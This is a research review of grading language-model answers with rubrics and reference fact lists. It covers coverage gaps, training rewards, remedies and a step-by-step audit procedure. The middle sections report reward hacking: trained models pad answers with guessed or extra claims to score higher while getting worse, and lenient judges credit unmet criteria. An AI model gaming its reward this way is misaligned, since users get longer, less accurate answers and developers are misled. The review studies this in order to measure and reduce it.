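Models can find many more of the experts' criteria when they have documents to search. In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) used four tasks that involve reviewing business documents and reporting problems. GPT-5.6 Sol searched the documents in several ways, such as going through contract clauses or following a name from one document to another. It produced 336 to 478 candidate criteria per task, which together covered 87.6% of the experts' criteria.

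A rubric that long is impractical, so the system ranked the candidate criteria without seeing the experts' list. Karkehabadi and colleagues also chose candidates using the experts' list, which shows how much a better selection from the same pool could cover.

| Criteria kept | Coverage when ranked without the experts' list | Coverage when chosen using the experts' list |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7% | 44.5% |
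| 30 | 24.3% | 81.6% |
| 60 | 34.9% | 87.6% |
| 100 | 53.1% | 87.6% |
| 200 | 72.2% | 87.6% |

The 60 top-ranked criteria missed about 65% of the experts' criteria. Ranking accounted for about 53 of those percentage points, because the pool contained these criteria but they fell outside the top 60. The other 12 points were criteria that the model never generated.

The ranking rule probably increased this loss. It scored each candidate by its similarity to its five nearest neighbours in the pool, which favours requirements that the model had written several times in different words, so the top 60 could contain many near-duplicates. The list from a single call to the same model covered about 78% of the experts' criteria, so unless that list was very long, it was a better rubric than the top of the ranked pool. This way of choosing criteria worked poorly in the study, but other ways may do better.

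The figures also depend on GPT-5.6 Sol's own judgment, because it decided which generated criteria matched the experts' and no person checked the matches.

A new way of searching the documents raised coverage by 6 to 10 points, while generating more criteria with the existing searches raised it by at most 1.5.

### When the experts' list is the standard

These coverage figures are calculated as if the experts' list were complete and correct, so a model's valid criterion counts as an error if the experts didn't think of it. Both *RubricBench* and *RubricRAG* call criteria that aren't on the experts' list "hallucinations". In *RubricBench*, they make up 54–76% of the model-written criteria, depending on the method. Some are real errors, such as a demand for a particular software library that nobody had requested, but the percentage doesn't show how many were valid.

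The large gain in accuracy from human criteria is better evidence that the models' lists are worse, because it doesn't depend on matching criteria one by one. This evidence still relies on people's preferences being right.

The percentage can also change a lot depending on what counts as a match. Dhole and Agichtein scored the similarity of criteria from 0 to 1. When a model wrote rubrics from the question alone, 8.7% of its criteria had no match above 0.1, but 55.7% had none above 0.2.

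In one of their examples, a woman in labour at a small rural health post asks what to do if there are complications. One of the model's criteria rewards telling her to seek a transfer immediately if she is unsure. This advice seems sensible, but the physicians' list has no close equivalent. That list also conflicts with itself. It gives 7 points for saying that light pressure may help in a prolonged labour, and deducts 10 for advising light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions.

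A worse fault in the model's list is that all five of its negative criteria describe good behaviour, such as not downplaying the urgency. If a judge applied them literally, an answer that did everything right would gain 17 points and lose 17, for a score of 0. If this mistake is common, it could explain why the same answers averaged −0.035 with the model's rubrics and 0.366 with the physicians' rubrics. A person can find such mistakes just by reading the list.

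Another option is to compare how two rubrics rank the same answers instead of comparing their criteria. Chen and colleagues, who developed GenRubric, did this with eight answers to each of 700 questions. Rankings from their best model's rubrics had an average correlation of 0.457 with rankings from experts' rubrics, compared with 0.434 for GPT-5.2's rubrics. Among the three answers that the experts' rubrics scored highest, the best correlation was only 0.209, so the models' rubrics were much less useful for comparing strong answers.

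Comparing rankings doesn't penalise a rubric for containing different criteria, but it still assumes that the experts' ranking is right. Agreement among a model's own rubrics isn't a good substitute, because the model may leave the same things out every time. In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues report that rubrics from one model tend to be consistent with each other but differ from those of other models.

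### Examining the disagreements

Examining cases where two grading methods disagree can settle some of these questions. *LEXARA-RF* (Palani and Setlur, 2026) does this for 120 responses from systems that answer questions about data with a chart and a short explanation. It scores each response both by comparing it with references and by applying 13 checks that need no reference. These checks are fixed in advance rather than written by a model for each question. One of them recalculates the chart's values from the data.

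The two kinds of score differed noticeably for 36 responses. Two annotators classified these cases:

- 44% were valid alternatives to the reference.
- 32% differed only in phrasing.
- 24% were true errors, which Palani and Setlur count against the reference-free checks.

If the annotators hadn't classified the 36 disagreements, someone who trusted the references could have blamed the reference-free checks for all of them. But the annotators didn't classify the other 84 responses, where both scores could have been wrong in the same way. Charts are also easier to check than most written answers, because a program can recalculate the values.

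A builder can check model-written criteria in a similar way, by mixing them with human ones and asking experts, who aren't told who wrote which, whether a good answer should meet each criterion. This could change the error rate considerably. In *RubricBench*, about 11 of the 15 criteria on an average OpenRubric list had no human match, an error rate of 73%. If experts accepted five of those 11, the rate would fall to about 40%.

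## What happens when models are trained on fact lists

When developers use a fact list or rubric as a training reward, as in the HealthBench experiments above, a gap in the list affects both the model's grade and how it learns to write.

### From a blind spot to a habit

The usual reward is the weighted share of the criteria that an answer meets. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the general form as a weighted sum, which many systems divide by the total weight:

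reward = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here w is a criterion's weight, and s is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. Suppose a list about the Marle Bridge has three facts: the ban on motor vehicles (weight 5), the cracks in the girders (3) and the £4 million repair cost (2).

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| The ban and the cracks | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| The same, plus the false claim that the bridge dates from 1931 | 0.80 |
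| The same, plus the true claim that pedestrians may cross | 0.80 |
| The same, plus a wrong guess at the cost | 0.80 |
| The same, plus a right guess at the cost | 10/10 = 1.00 |

As with unweighted coverage, adding a claim never lowers the reward, so guessing is always worthwhile. A guess at the cost with a one-in-ten chance of being right adds 0.02 to the expected reward, even though it is wrong nine times out of ten. A penalty for contradictions, like GAMUT's, would discourage wrong guesses about the cost but not the claim about 1931, because no fact on the list contradicts it.

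In a one-off test, this flaw makes some scores too high but doesn't change the model's answers. But training with GRPO, a common method, makes a model's above-average answers to each question more likely. An answer with a lucky guess scores above average, so training reinforces everything in it, including any false claims. Over thousands of questions, the model can learn to add claims whenever one of them might match the list, but this training doesn't teach it to mention the pedestrians.

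### Credit that the judge shouldn't give

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested what a model learns from this kind of reward. Reward hacking means that a model raises its reward while getting worse at what the developer wanted. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions. Each question came from one of four existing datasets and had its own rubric. They used another 1,391 medical and 2,201 science questions for testing.

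Mahmoud and colleagues trained the model once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results but took no part in training. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit. They counted a credit as wrong if all three panel models rejected it.

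| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits that were wrong, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits that were wrong, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score after medical training (0.214 before) | Peak of 0.293, then 0.277 | Peak of 0.319, then 0.316 |

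With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off. Training a larger model didn't help. In medicine, wrong credits rose by about 25 percentage points whether the model had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters.

The two judges made similar kinds of mistakes, but the weak one made about seven times as many. In a third of the cases, the judge accepted one part of a criterion that required two. Limiting each criterion to a single fact should prevent this, but it wouldn't stop the judge from inferring a claim the answer never made or accepting an answer that was merely on the right topic.

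Some of the credits counted as the strong judge's errors may have been correct. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with human experts on other answers, the strong judge did about as well as the panel's members. Its F1 scores were 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, while the panel members' scores ranged from 79.4 to 81.3. The weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

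The weak judge's rewards couldn't show when to stop training, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a signal that didn't require a second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood, relative to the likelihood with the rubric, peaked within 100 steps of the panel's best score in every main run.

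### Qualities that the rubric leaves out

A better judge can't enforce a criterion that isn't in the rubric. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three judges compare answers from the original model and the model trained on medicine with the strong judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same panel preferred the original model on 78.4%.

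The paper's breakdown of individual comparisons leaves out ties, which changes the figures slightly, to 86.3% and 82.2% of 432 prompts. On 304 of these prompts, the panel preferred the trained model when judging with the rubric and the original model when judging without it.

Without the rubric, the judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
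| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help explain the pattern. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, answers met more of the first kind (up from 27.6% to 42.5%) and fewer of the second (down from 51.6% to 49.6%). The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Mahmoud and colleagues note that these are correlations and don't prove that the imbalance caused the decline.

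The stronger judge reduced the damage. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, the falls were 1.65 and 0.31. Much of the loss with the weak judge therefore came from its mistakes, but the model trained with the strong judge was still rated lower than the original.

The reversal was milder on HealthBench's questions. Leaving out ties, judges with HealthBench's rubrics preferred the trained model on 68% of prompts, and judges without them preferred the original on 57%. Mahmoud and colleagues link this to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, in which 22.5% of the weight goes to avoiding faults. But the model hadn't trained on those rubrics, and the judges without them couldn't have been affected by them. A more likely reason those judges were milder is that the trained model's answers were shorter on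 these questions, at about 3,400 characters.

### Judges without a rubric can be wrong too

The 78.4% is based on ratings by three language models, and their prompt influenced it. The prompt scores factual correctness by the number of false claims, with 5 for one or two and 1 for five or more. A long answer can therefore get a lower rating than a short one even if the same share of its claims is false. In a sample of 200 prompts, answers that met more of the criteria for including something contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed.

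Changing the prompt can change which model wins. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared several trained models with the original Qwen2.5 7B, using the prompt from Mahmoud and colleagues. One trained model won 20.7% of the time with that prompt and 88.6% with a prompt from another study.

Judges can also disagree with each other. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3 4B on science rubrics, then had two judges compare its answers with the original model's, without a rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the original 1.2% of the time and GPT-5.6-luna 90.3%, not counting ties and inconsistent verdicts. The trained model's answers were more complete but also more repetitive, and the judges seem to have weighed these qualities differently.

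The evidence is stronger in medicine, where both judges preferred the original model. The paper also tested the medical models on physician-written criteria that weren't used in training. These criteria check whether an answer gets the decision right for the patient. The original model scored 54.1 and the trained one 26.0. A language model did the scoring, but it agreed with physicians nearly as much as they agreed with each other (0.62 and 0.65). In creative writing, both judges preferred the trained model, so the loss isn't inevitable.

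### From rubrics to lists of reference facts

Mahmoud and colleagues took their rubrics from RubricHub, a large collection that models generated from reference answers. These rubrics contain more than reference facts. Criteria about stating facts carry 70.6% of the weight, and most of the rest goes to safety disclaimers and style. The rubrics can also include points missing from the reference, as in the boric acid example from Gunjal and colleagues, who told their model that the reference was "not necessarily exhaustive".

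A plain list of reference facts has no criteria for avoiding errors, so training on one would reward adding claims at least as much. But the list gives no credit for disclaimers or formatting, and such credit may have caused some of the extra length. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train on such a list, so their 78.4% isn't an estimate of the effect of training on one.

Some developers use rewards close to a plain list of facts. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) describes a reward based on key points from reference answers. A model picks one- or two-word keywords for each point, and training rewards answers for including them.

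*From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides closer evidence. Two models listed the key points for each of 4,000 prompts, using a reference or source document where there was one, and a third model merged the lists. Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen3 4B with different rewards.

| Reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Coverage of key points | Claims per answer |
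|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| No unsupported sentences | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Coverage | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| Both, with equal weight | 25.8% | 0.480 | 23.0 |

Training on either reward alone improved what that reward measured and made the other measure worse. A second model showed the same trade-off. When trained on the coverage reward alone, Qwen3 4B wrote more than twice as many claims, and far fewer of its answers were free of unsupported sentences.

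The model's accuracy per claim may not have fallen. If each claim had a 91% chance of being supported, independently of the others, an answer with 16 claims would pass 22% of the time and one with 36 claims only 3%. Training on coverage also gave the best results of any reward on creative writing, raising the model's win rate against a fixed opponent from 20.8% to 37.6%.

Real reference answers can cause another problem because they may contain facts that the model can't check. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) trained a customer-support model on claims from human operators' replies. The knowledge base and customer records available to the model fully supported only 74.8% of those claims, often because the operators could see records that the model couldn't. The table compares four rewards. A judge flagged answers that contained unsupported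 or distorted claims or broke a response rule.

| Reward | Answers flagged | Responses that met the customer's need |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of verified claims | 76.7% | 86.8% |
| Precision | 24.8% | 61.8% |
| F1, using all of the operators' claims | 39.1% | 72.6% |
| F1, using only verified claims | 32.5% | 68.3% |

Removing the unverified claims from the list reduced the number of flagged answers, but the reward also had to include precision. Training on coverage alone, even with only verified claims on the list, produced a model with a higher share of flagged answers than the untrained model (68.6%).

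### Rewarding precision together with coverage

Ryu and colleagues changed the reward to combine precision with coverage. Their method, FORK, splits an answer into units of about one sentence and counts a unit towards precision only if it is both correct and necessary. To decide which units are necessary, FORK gives each criterion one point and divides that point among the units that address the criterion. If two sentences report the cracks in the bridge, each gets half a point. A judge then sets the minimum credit a unit needs to count as necessary.

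The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B on RubricHub's medical test questions. GPT-5.4 compared each trained model with the original without seeing the rubric.

| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Win rate against the original | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Coverage, with two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
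| Coverage, with new criteria added at each step | 38.7% | 26.8% | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| A judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| Precision and coverage (FORK) | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The two general criteria required every part of an answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct. They barely helped, perhaps because they were only two items on a long list. FORK had a much higher win rate and kept most of the gain in coverage. Giving coverage slightly more weight in FORK raised coverage to 35.8%, the same as with the coverage reward. FORK improved the win rate less in science, where it was 38.6% with the coverage reward and 61.5% with FORK.

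FORK penalises true claims that are missing from its fact list, as does any precision score based on an incomplete reference. Training a model with FORK would therefore teach it to leave out the fact that pedestrians may cross the bridge.

Stoianov and colleagues avoid this by measuring precision against the evidence that the model retrieved, so a supported fact from outside the operator's reply doesn't lower it. The core of their final reward is:

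precision × (0.3 + 0.7 × coverage)

An answer with perfect precision and no coverage gets 0.3, while F1 would give it 0. A good answer that differs from the reference can therefore still get some credit. Replacing F1 with this formula and keeping the rest of the reward the same reduced the share of flagged answers from 17.2% to 12.3%.

They also tried rewarding the model for following the operators' answer templates, but matching the operators more closely didn't make it more useful. In a trial with customers, the company closed 78.6% of this model's conversations without a human operator, compared with 84.4% for the final model, which was trained without this reward. Experts found critical errors in 2.8% of the conversations they reviewed from the rewarded model and 0.9% of those from the final model.

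### Grouping criteria so that one can't replace another

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers a different explanation for the loss of quality. When a reward adds up separate criteria, a model can make up for missing the most important one by meeting several easy ones. The researchers showed this by editing 300 medical answers before any training. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9.

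Their remedy, ProRubric, has a model rewrite a checklist of 20 to 30 criteria as two to five broader ones. An answer gets credit for a broader criterion only if it meets every part and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. The table gives the medical results for Qwen3 4B. Appropriateness is the score on the physicians' criteria that weren't used in training, and coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each question.

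| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Separate criteria, added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| The same criteria, grouped but not rewritten | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| The same criteria, with one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the original criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, so the way a reward combines criteria matters. But ProRubric still left the model far below where it started. In medicine, it did no better than the simpler method of having the judge read the whole checklist and give one score. In science, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points on a separate measure of appropriateness, while the simpler methods recovered at most 3.2.

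The results also support Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that the rubrics leave out important qualities. The researchers added a criterion requiring an answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. This raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 with the original checklist and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric. Some gain was likely because the new criterion resembles the physicians' criteria. Its weight was also large, between a fifth and half of the original checklist's total, which may be why it helped more than the two general criteria that Ryu and colleagues tested. The missing criterion and how scores were added up both seem to have contributed to the loss.

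### Rubrics that change during training

Another approach is to vary the rubric during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out some criteria at random at each step, which can make the list harder to exploit but can't supply a missing fact. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues for repairing a rubric's defects before training starts.

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search for information and write long reports with citations, adding grading criteria during training. Before training, another model searched the web for each question and wrote a first set of criteria, which stayed in use throughout. At each training step, this second model compared several of the trained model's answers and proposed new criteria. Some rewarded strengths or newly found information that the existing criteria didn't cover, while others penalised bad habits, such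 as copying retrieved text word for word to score well on citations.

To limit the number of criteria, the system drops any new one on which all the answers get the same score, then keeps those that best distinguish between the answers. If every answer omits a fact, a new criterion for that fact is dropped. The fact can still enter the rubric through the first web search, or later if one answer includes it.

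Training with this method raised the model's average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. Training with only the first set of criteria scored at most about 2 points lower, so most of the gain didn't depend on changing the criteria, although the gap widened as training went on. In a shorter test of fixed rubrics, the average was 56.7 with rubrics based on a web search and 55.6 with rubrics that a model wrote without searching.

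All four benchmarks score answers with rubrics, so we can't tell from these gains whether judges without a rubric would also prefer the trained model. The comparison by Ryu and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that they would. In it, a model trained with OnlineRubrics, a similar method that adds criteria at each step, beat the original model only 10.6% of the time.

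## Auditing a reference-based grade, step by step

A score doesn't show whether the reference is complete and correct, so a builder has to check the reference separately. The steps below use the Marle Bridge example, where Answer B got full marks by copying a reference that had one fact wrong and four missing.

Auditing every question would usually take too long, so a builder can do every step on a random sample. Questions that already look suspicious are worth auditing too, but the builder should leave them out of any estimate of how common errors are.

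### 1. Decide what the grade should measure

The builder writes down what the grade measures (correctness, coverage or both), who the answers are for, and what makes a fact relevant. For the bridge, the rule might be to list facts that help someone understand the closure or plan a journey, which would include the free ferry but not the year of construction.

The builder should set the rule for which facts to include before seeing the results, because someone who knows which system would gain from a fact can easily find a reason to include it or leave it out. The builder should also decide how finely to split facts and when two wordings count as the same fact, because the next step compares two lists.

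### 2. Have someone write a second list

A second author now lists the facts a good answer needs, using the question, the relevance rule and their own search. They shouldn't see the reference or any system's answer. Editing the existing list would be faster, but that list could bias their choices. This risk remained in GAMUT even with a fresh search. NIST's assessors needed two and a half hours per list, so 30 questions would take about 75 hours at that rate.

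Suppose the second author lists six facts about the bridge: the closing date, the cracks, the ban on motor vehicles, the reopening in November, pedestrian access and the free ferry. Two of these are missing from the reference, and the reopening month conflicts with it. The second author left out the repair cost and the county's order, but that isn't a reason to delete those two facts if they meet the rule.

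### 3. Check a sample of the out-of-reference claims

Next, the builder splits every system's answers into claims and selects the out-of-reference ones. A person checks a random sample of these against outside evidence, without knowing which system made them, and labels each one true, false or unsettled. The person also decides whether each true claim meets the relevance rule.

Answer A makes three such claims. The ones about pedestrians and the bus are true and relevant, and the one about 1931 is false.

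Each system needs its own sample, because systems differ in how much correct content they add. With 100 claims per system, the estimated share of true claims will usually be within about 10 percentage points of the actual share. That is enough to distinguish a system that mostly adds facts from one that mostly adds errors, but not to distinguish two similar systems.

The person checking will also make mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that errors in human labels carry over into the results of an audit, but also explains that known error rates make a correction possible. In the simplest case, where every claim gets a yes or no:

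true share = (share accepted − share of false claims accepted) ÷ (share of true claims accepted − share of false claims accepted)

If a checker accepts 80% of true claims, 5% of false ones and 50% of the sample, the corrected share of true claims in the sample is (0.50 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or 60%. The builder can estimate the two error rates by mixing in claims known to be true or false.

### 4. Check every contradiction in both directions

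When an answer contradicts the reference, the builder looks for evidence against each. Both may be right if they describe different dates or conditions. In the example, the county's closure notice confirms the November date in Answer A, so the reference's September date is wrong. So three of the four claims in A that didn't match the reference are true, and one is false.

A grader that splits only the reference into facts marks a contradicted fact as missing. To find contradictions, the builder has to compare each fact marked missing with what the answer says on the same subject.

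This step can't find an error that every system repeats. If all the answers had copied September, none of them would have contradicted the reference. The builder should also check some reference facts that every answer matched, preferably by having someone work them out again without seeing the originals.

*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes a similar check on 1,047 medical calculations. Automated agents recomputed the answers and agreed with each other strongly enough to settle 887 of them. Of these, 220 differed from the original by more than 5%, and the agents judged another 66 to have no valid answer. The paper concludes that at least 27.3% of the original answers are probably wrong, though this assumes that the agents were right whenever they disagreed with the original. A separate audit in the same project put the error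 rate at 26.6%. The similar rates are reassuring, but the two audits could have flagged different items.

### 5. Repair the list without favouring some systems

The builder can now change September to November, and add pedestrian access and the ferry from the second list and the bus diversion from Answer A. The repaired list has nine facts but still lacks the rule that heavy lorries must use the motorway bridge, because neither author listed it and neither answer mentioned it.

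The bus diversion belongs on the list, but adding it helps A, the system that supplied it. A's coverage of the facts rises from 6/8 to 7/9, while B's falls from 5/8 to 5/9. If a third system had mentioned the lorry rule but nobody had collected its claims, it would get no credit for an equally useful fact. Adding facts from only some systems' answers favours those systems, even when every added fact is true.

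In *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for search systems. They ranked 11 systems on four benchmarks, using a language model to judge every document that any system found. Then, for one family of systems at a time, they treated the documents that only that family had found as irrelevant. This reversed the order of 19 pairs of systems: ten on one benchmark, eight on another, one on a third and none on the fourth. The effect was smallest where the families found many of the same documents.

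A builder can run the same test on a fact list by removing the facts that only one system supplied, regrading, and seeing how much that system's score drops. To avoid the bias, the builder should check claims from every system equally. A new system's claims need the same check before anyone compares its score with earlier systems' scores.

### 6. Regrade every system

The builder regrades all the systems with the repaired list, including those whose answers nobody questioned, and keeps the judge and its prompt the same. In the example, A now ranks above B.

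A small change in the ranking could be due to chance. To test for this, Nelson and colleagues drew 10,000 new sets of questions from the original ones and ranked the systems on each set. They treated the order of two systems as uncertain if it reversed in more than 5% of the sets.

A ranking can also stay the same when an audit misses most of the errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined how correcting the labels in image benchmarks affected the scores of 103 models. On ImageNet-A, corrections proposed by model judges left the ranking almost the same (tau = 0.99), but the judges had missed almost all the errors that a human annotator found. A builder should therefore report whether the ranking changed, how many errors the audit found, and the method used to find them.

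### 7. Report coverage, contradictions and unsettled claims separately

The table shows the bridge scores before and after the audit.

| | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 4/6 | 7/9 | 6/6 | 5/9 |
| Claims supported | 4/8 | 7/8 | 6/6 | 5/6 |
| Claims contradicted | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0/6 | 1/6 |
| Claims unsettled | 3/8 | 0/8 | 0/6 | 0/6 |

A has one contradicted claim both before and after the audit, but the first was the correct month and the second is the false construction date. A single precision score would not have shown this difference.

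In a real audit, many claims will remain unsettled because the builder checks only a sample. Suppose evidence supports 60% of a system's claims, contradicts 10% and leaves 30% unsettled. Precision is then between 60% and 90%. If 60% of a random sample of the unsettled claims turn out to be true, the best estimate of precision is 78%.

### Estimating what both lists miss

Both authors and both answers left out the lorry rule, so the audit couldn't find it. Capture–recapture, a method biologists use to count animals, can give a rough estimate of how many such facts remain. Biologists catch and tag some animals, release them, and see how many in a second catch have tags.

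Suppose one author lists 20 facts and another lists 18, with 12 facts on both lists. Together they have 20 + 18 − 12 = 26 different facts. The second author found 12 of the first author's 20 facts, or 60%. If the second author also found 60% of all the relevant facts, then 18 is 60% of the total:

estimated total = facts on one list × facts on the other ÷ facts on both = 20 × 18 ÷ 12 = 30

About four facts would then be missing from both lists. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) derives a more careful formula for two people who each search for everything. The formula gives about five missing facts, with a standard deviation of about four, so the estimate is very uncertain even if its assumptions hold.

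The main assumption is that an author is equally likely to find every fact, which is unrealistic. Both authors will list the obvious facts, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Suppose ten of the 12 shared facts were so obvious that both authors were certain to list them. That leaves ten facts on one list and eight on the other, with two in common, so the estimate for the less obvious facts is 10 × 8 ÷ 2 = 40. Adding back the ten obvious facts gives a total of 50 instead of 30, so 24 facts are missing instead of four. Nobody knows which facts were certain to appear, so it's best to treat 30 as a minimum.

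Authors who use the same sources also tend to list the same facts, which lowers the estimate further. For this reason, *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of French health databases, recommends using at least three sources.

Choosing a different kind of source can help even more. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, estimated how many AI agent actions were missing from incomplete logs, giving each estimate a range that should contain the true number 95% of the time. With two logs that lost records in the same outages, the range contained the true number in only 10 of 277 test runs, not counting 23 that Theodoro excluded because of problems with their data. Adding a record of the system's final state raised the count from 10 to 269. Two lists written by similar language models could overlap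 in the same misleading way as the two logs, so a person with different sources would make a better second author.

The estimate also depends on matching the facts correctly. In one of Theodoro's simulations, the range contained the true number about 95% of the time when exact IDs linked the records, but only 40% of the time when the records were matched by what each action did. Facts have no IDs, so they have to be matched by content. In the bridge example, the true number of facts is ten. If the conflicting months count as the same fact, the two authors' lists share four facts and the estimate is 6 × 6 ÷ 4 = 9. If they don't, the lists share three facts and the estimate is 12.

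No published study appears to have used capture–recapture on reference facts, so these calculations are only an illustration. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) may have come closest in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, where they estimated how many useful pieces of a prompt their search had not yet found. They note that the estimate covers only what their search methods could eventually find. Theodoro also cites a project that used the method to count labelling errors found by language-model judges, but its ranges were too wide to improve on a simple count.

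A high estimate is a good reason to commission a third list. A low one doesn't establish that the list is complete.

### Tools for finding missing facts

Even expert lists often need this kind of audit. In *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026), experts checked rubrics for faults and found that 47% of the human-written ones and 37% of the model-written ones lacked at least one expected requirement. GPT-5.2 identified the incomplete rubrics with an F1 score of 0.69. Flagging every rubric would have scored between 0.54 and 0.64 at those rates, so simply asking a model whether a list is complete isn't much help.

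#### Searching for gaps with Rubricon

Rubricon, the system that deletes criteria weaker models meet more often than stronger ones, also searches for missing criteria. It starts with five draft rubrics and keeps the one that best separates a stronger model's answers from a weaker model's. After each step, Tkachenko and colleagues scored answers from eight models with the rubric and compared the resulting ranking with one from an expert's rubric. The table gives the average rank correlation over four benchmarks.

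| Step | What Rubricon does | Correlation | Average number of criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Keeps the best of five drafts | 0.364 | 20.6 |
| Gap fill | Adds criteria from the other drafts | 0.362 | 23.9 |
| Prompt coverage | Adds requirements stated in the question | 0.362 | 24.6 |
| Negative probing | Writes bad answers that the rubric might accept, then adds criteria for their faults | 0.388 | 28.3 |
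| Completeness probing | Writes an answer that meets every criterion, then adds what it still lacks | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| Pruning | Deletes misleading criteria | 0.408 | 26.7 |

Repeating the process raised the correlation to 0.428. Merging the drafts didn't help on average, but writing answers to expose the rubric's weaknesses did. The reviewer of those answers is given only the question and the answer, so the existing criteria can't influence its review. But GPT-5.1 did both the writing and the reviewing in these tests, so a fact it failed to produce could stay missing.

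The results also don't show how many missing criteria Rubricon found, because they measure only agreement with the experts' rankings. Some of the small differences may be noise, since one of the four benchmarks has only 28 tasks. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the finished rubric.

#### Comparing better and worse answers

*Too Many Questions* (Dietz, Farzi and colleagues, 2026) finds facts by comparing systems' answers. A judge picks the better of two answers to the same request, and a model writes a question that the better answer covers much more fully than the other. Repeating this produces up to 20 questions. For a request about the growing demand for avocados, one question is how much water it takes to grow an avocado in Morocco.

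Kendall's tau between the resulting rankings and the official ones from three 2025 TREC evaluations ranged from about 0.6 for the worst method tested to 0.8 for the best. Comparing answers gave the best results on some measures, but questions that a model wrote without seeing any answers often did nearly as well.

Dietz and colleagues designed this method to separate good systems with a short list, not a complete one. If every answer omits a fact, comparing the answers can't reveal it. The list also depends on which systems take part and which answers the judge prefers, so it can introduce the bias described in step 5.

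Dietz and Yang, in *Crucible @ Rag4Reports*, used the method in another evaluation, where its ranking agreed only moderately with the official one (tau of 0.39), though the official score also checked citations, which their method ignored. They then used the questions to guide a report-writing system. Its reports covered 42.5% of the assessors' facts, compared with 44.7% when a model had written the questions without seeing any answers. They advise organisers to keep people involved and not to rely on a single automatically written list.

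#### Letting a person choose the facts

In Dietz's annotation tool, a person chooses the facts before a model makes any suggestions. The person reads anonymised answers in random order, highlights useful passages and writes notes. A model then turns each note into a clear question, and the tool shows which answers would get credit for it, so the person can reword a question that is too broad or too narrow. After grading, the person checks whether the low-ranked answers lack useful information or contain some that the questions don't cover.

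This design should reduce anchoring, but the tool is a prototype and Dietz reports no measurements of how complete its lists are. Because the person works from systems' answers, they could miss a fact that no system gives. The final check also lets the person adjust the list until the ranking looks right. A builder who uses the tool should still have the second author write a list before seeing any answers, and should record every change made after the ranking is known.
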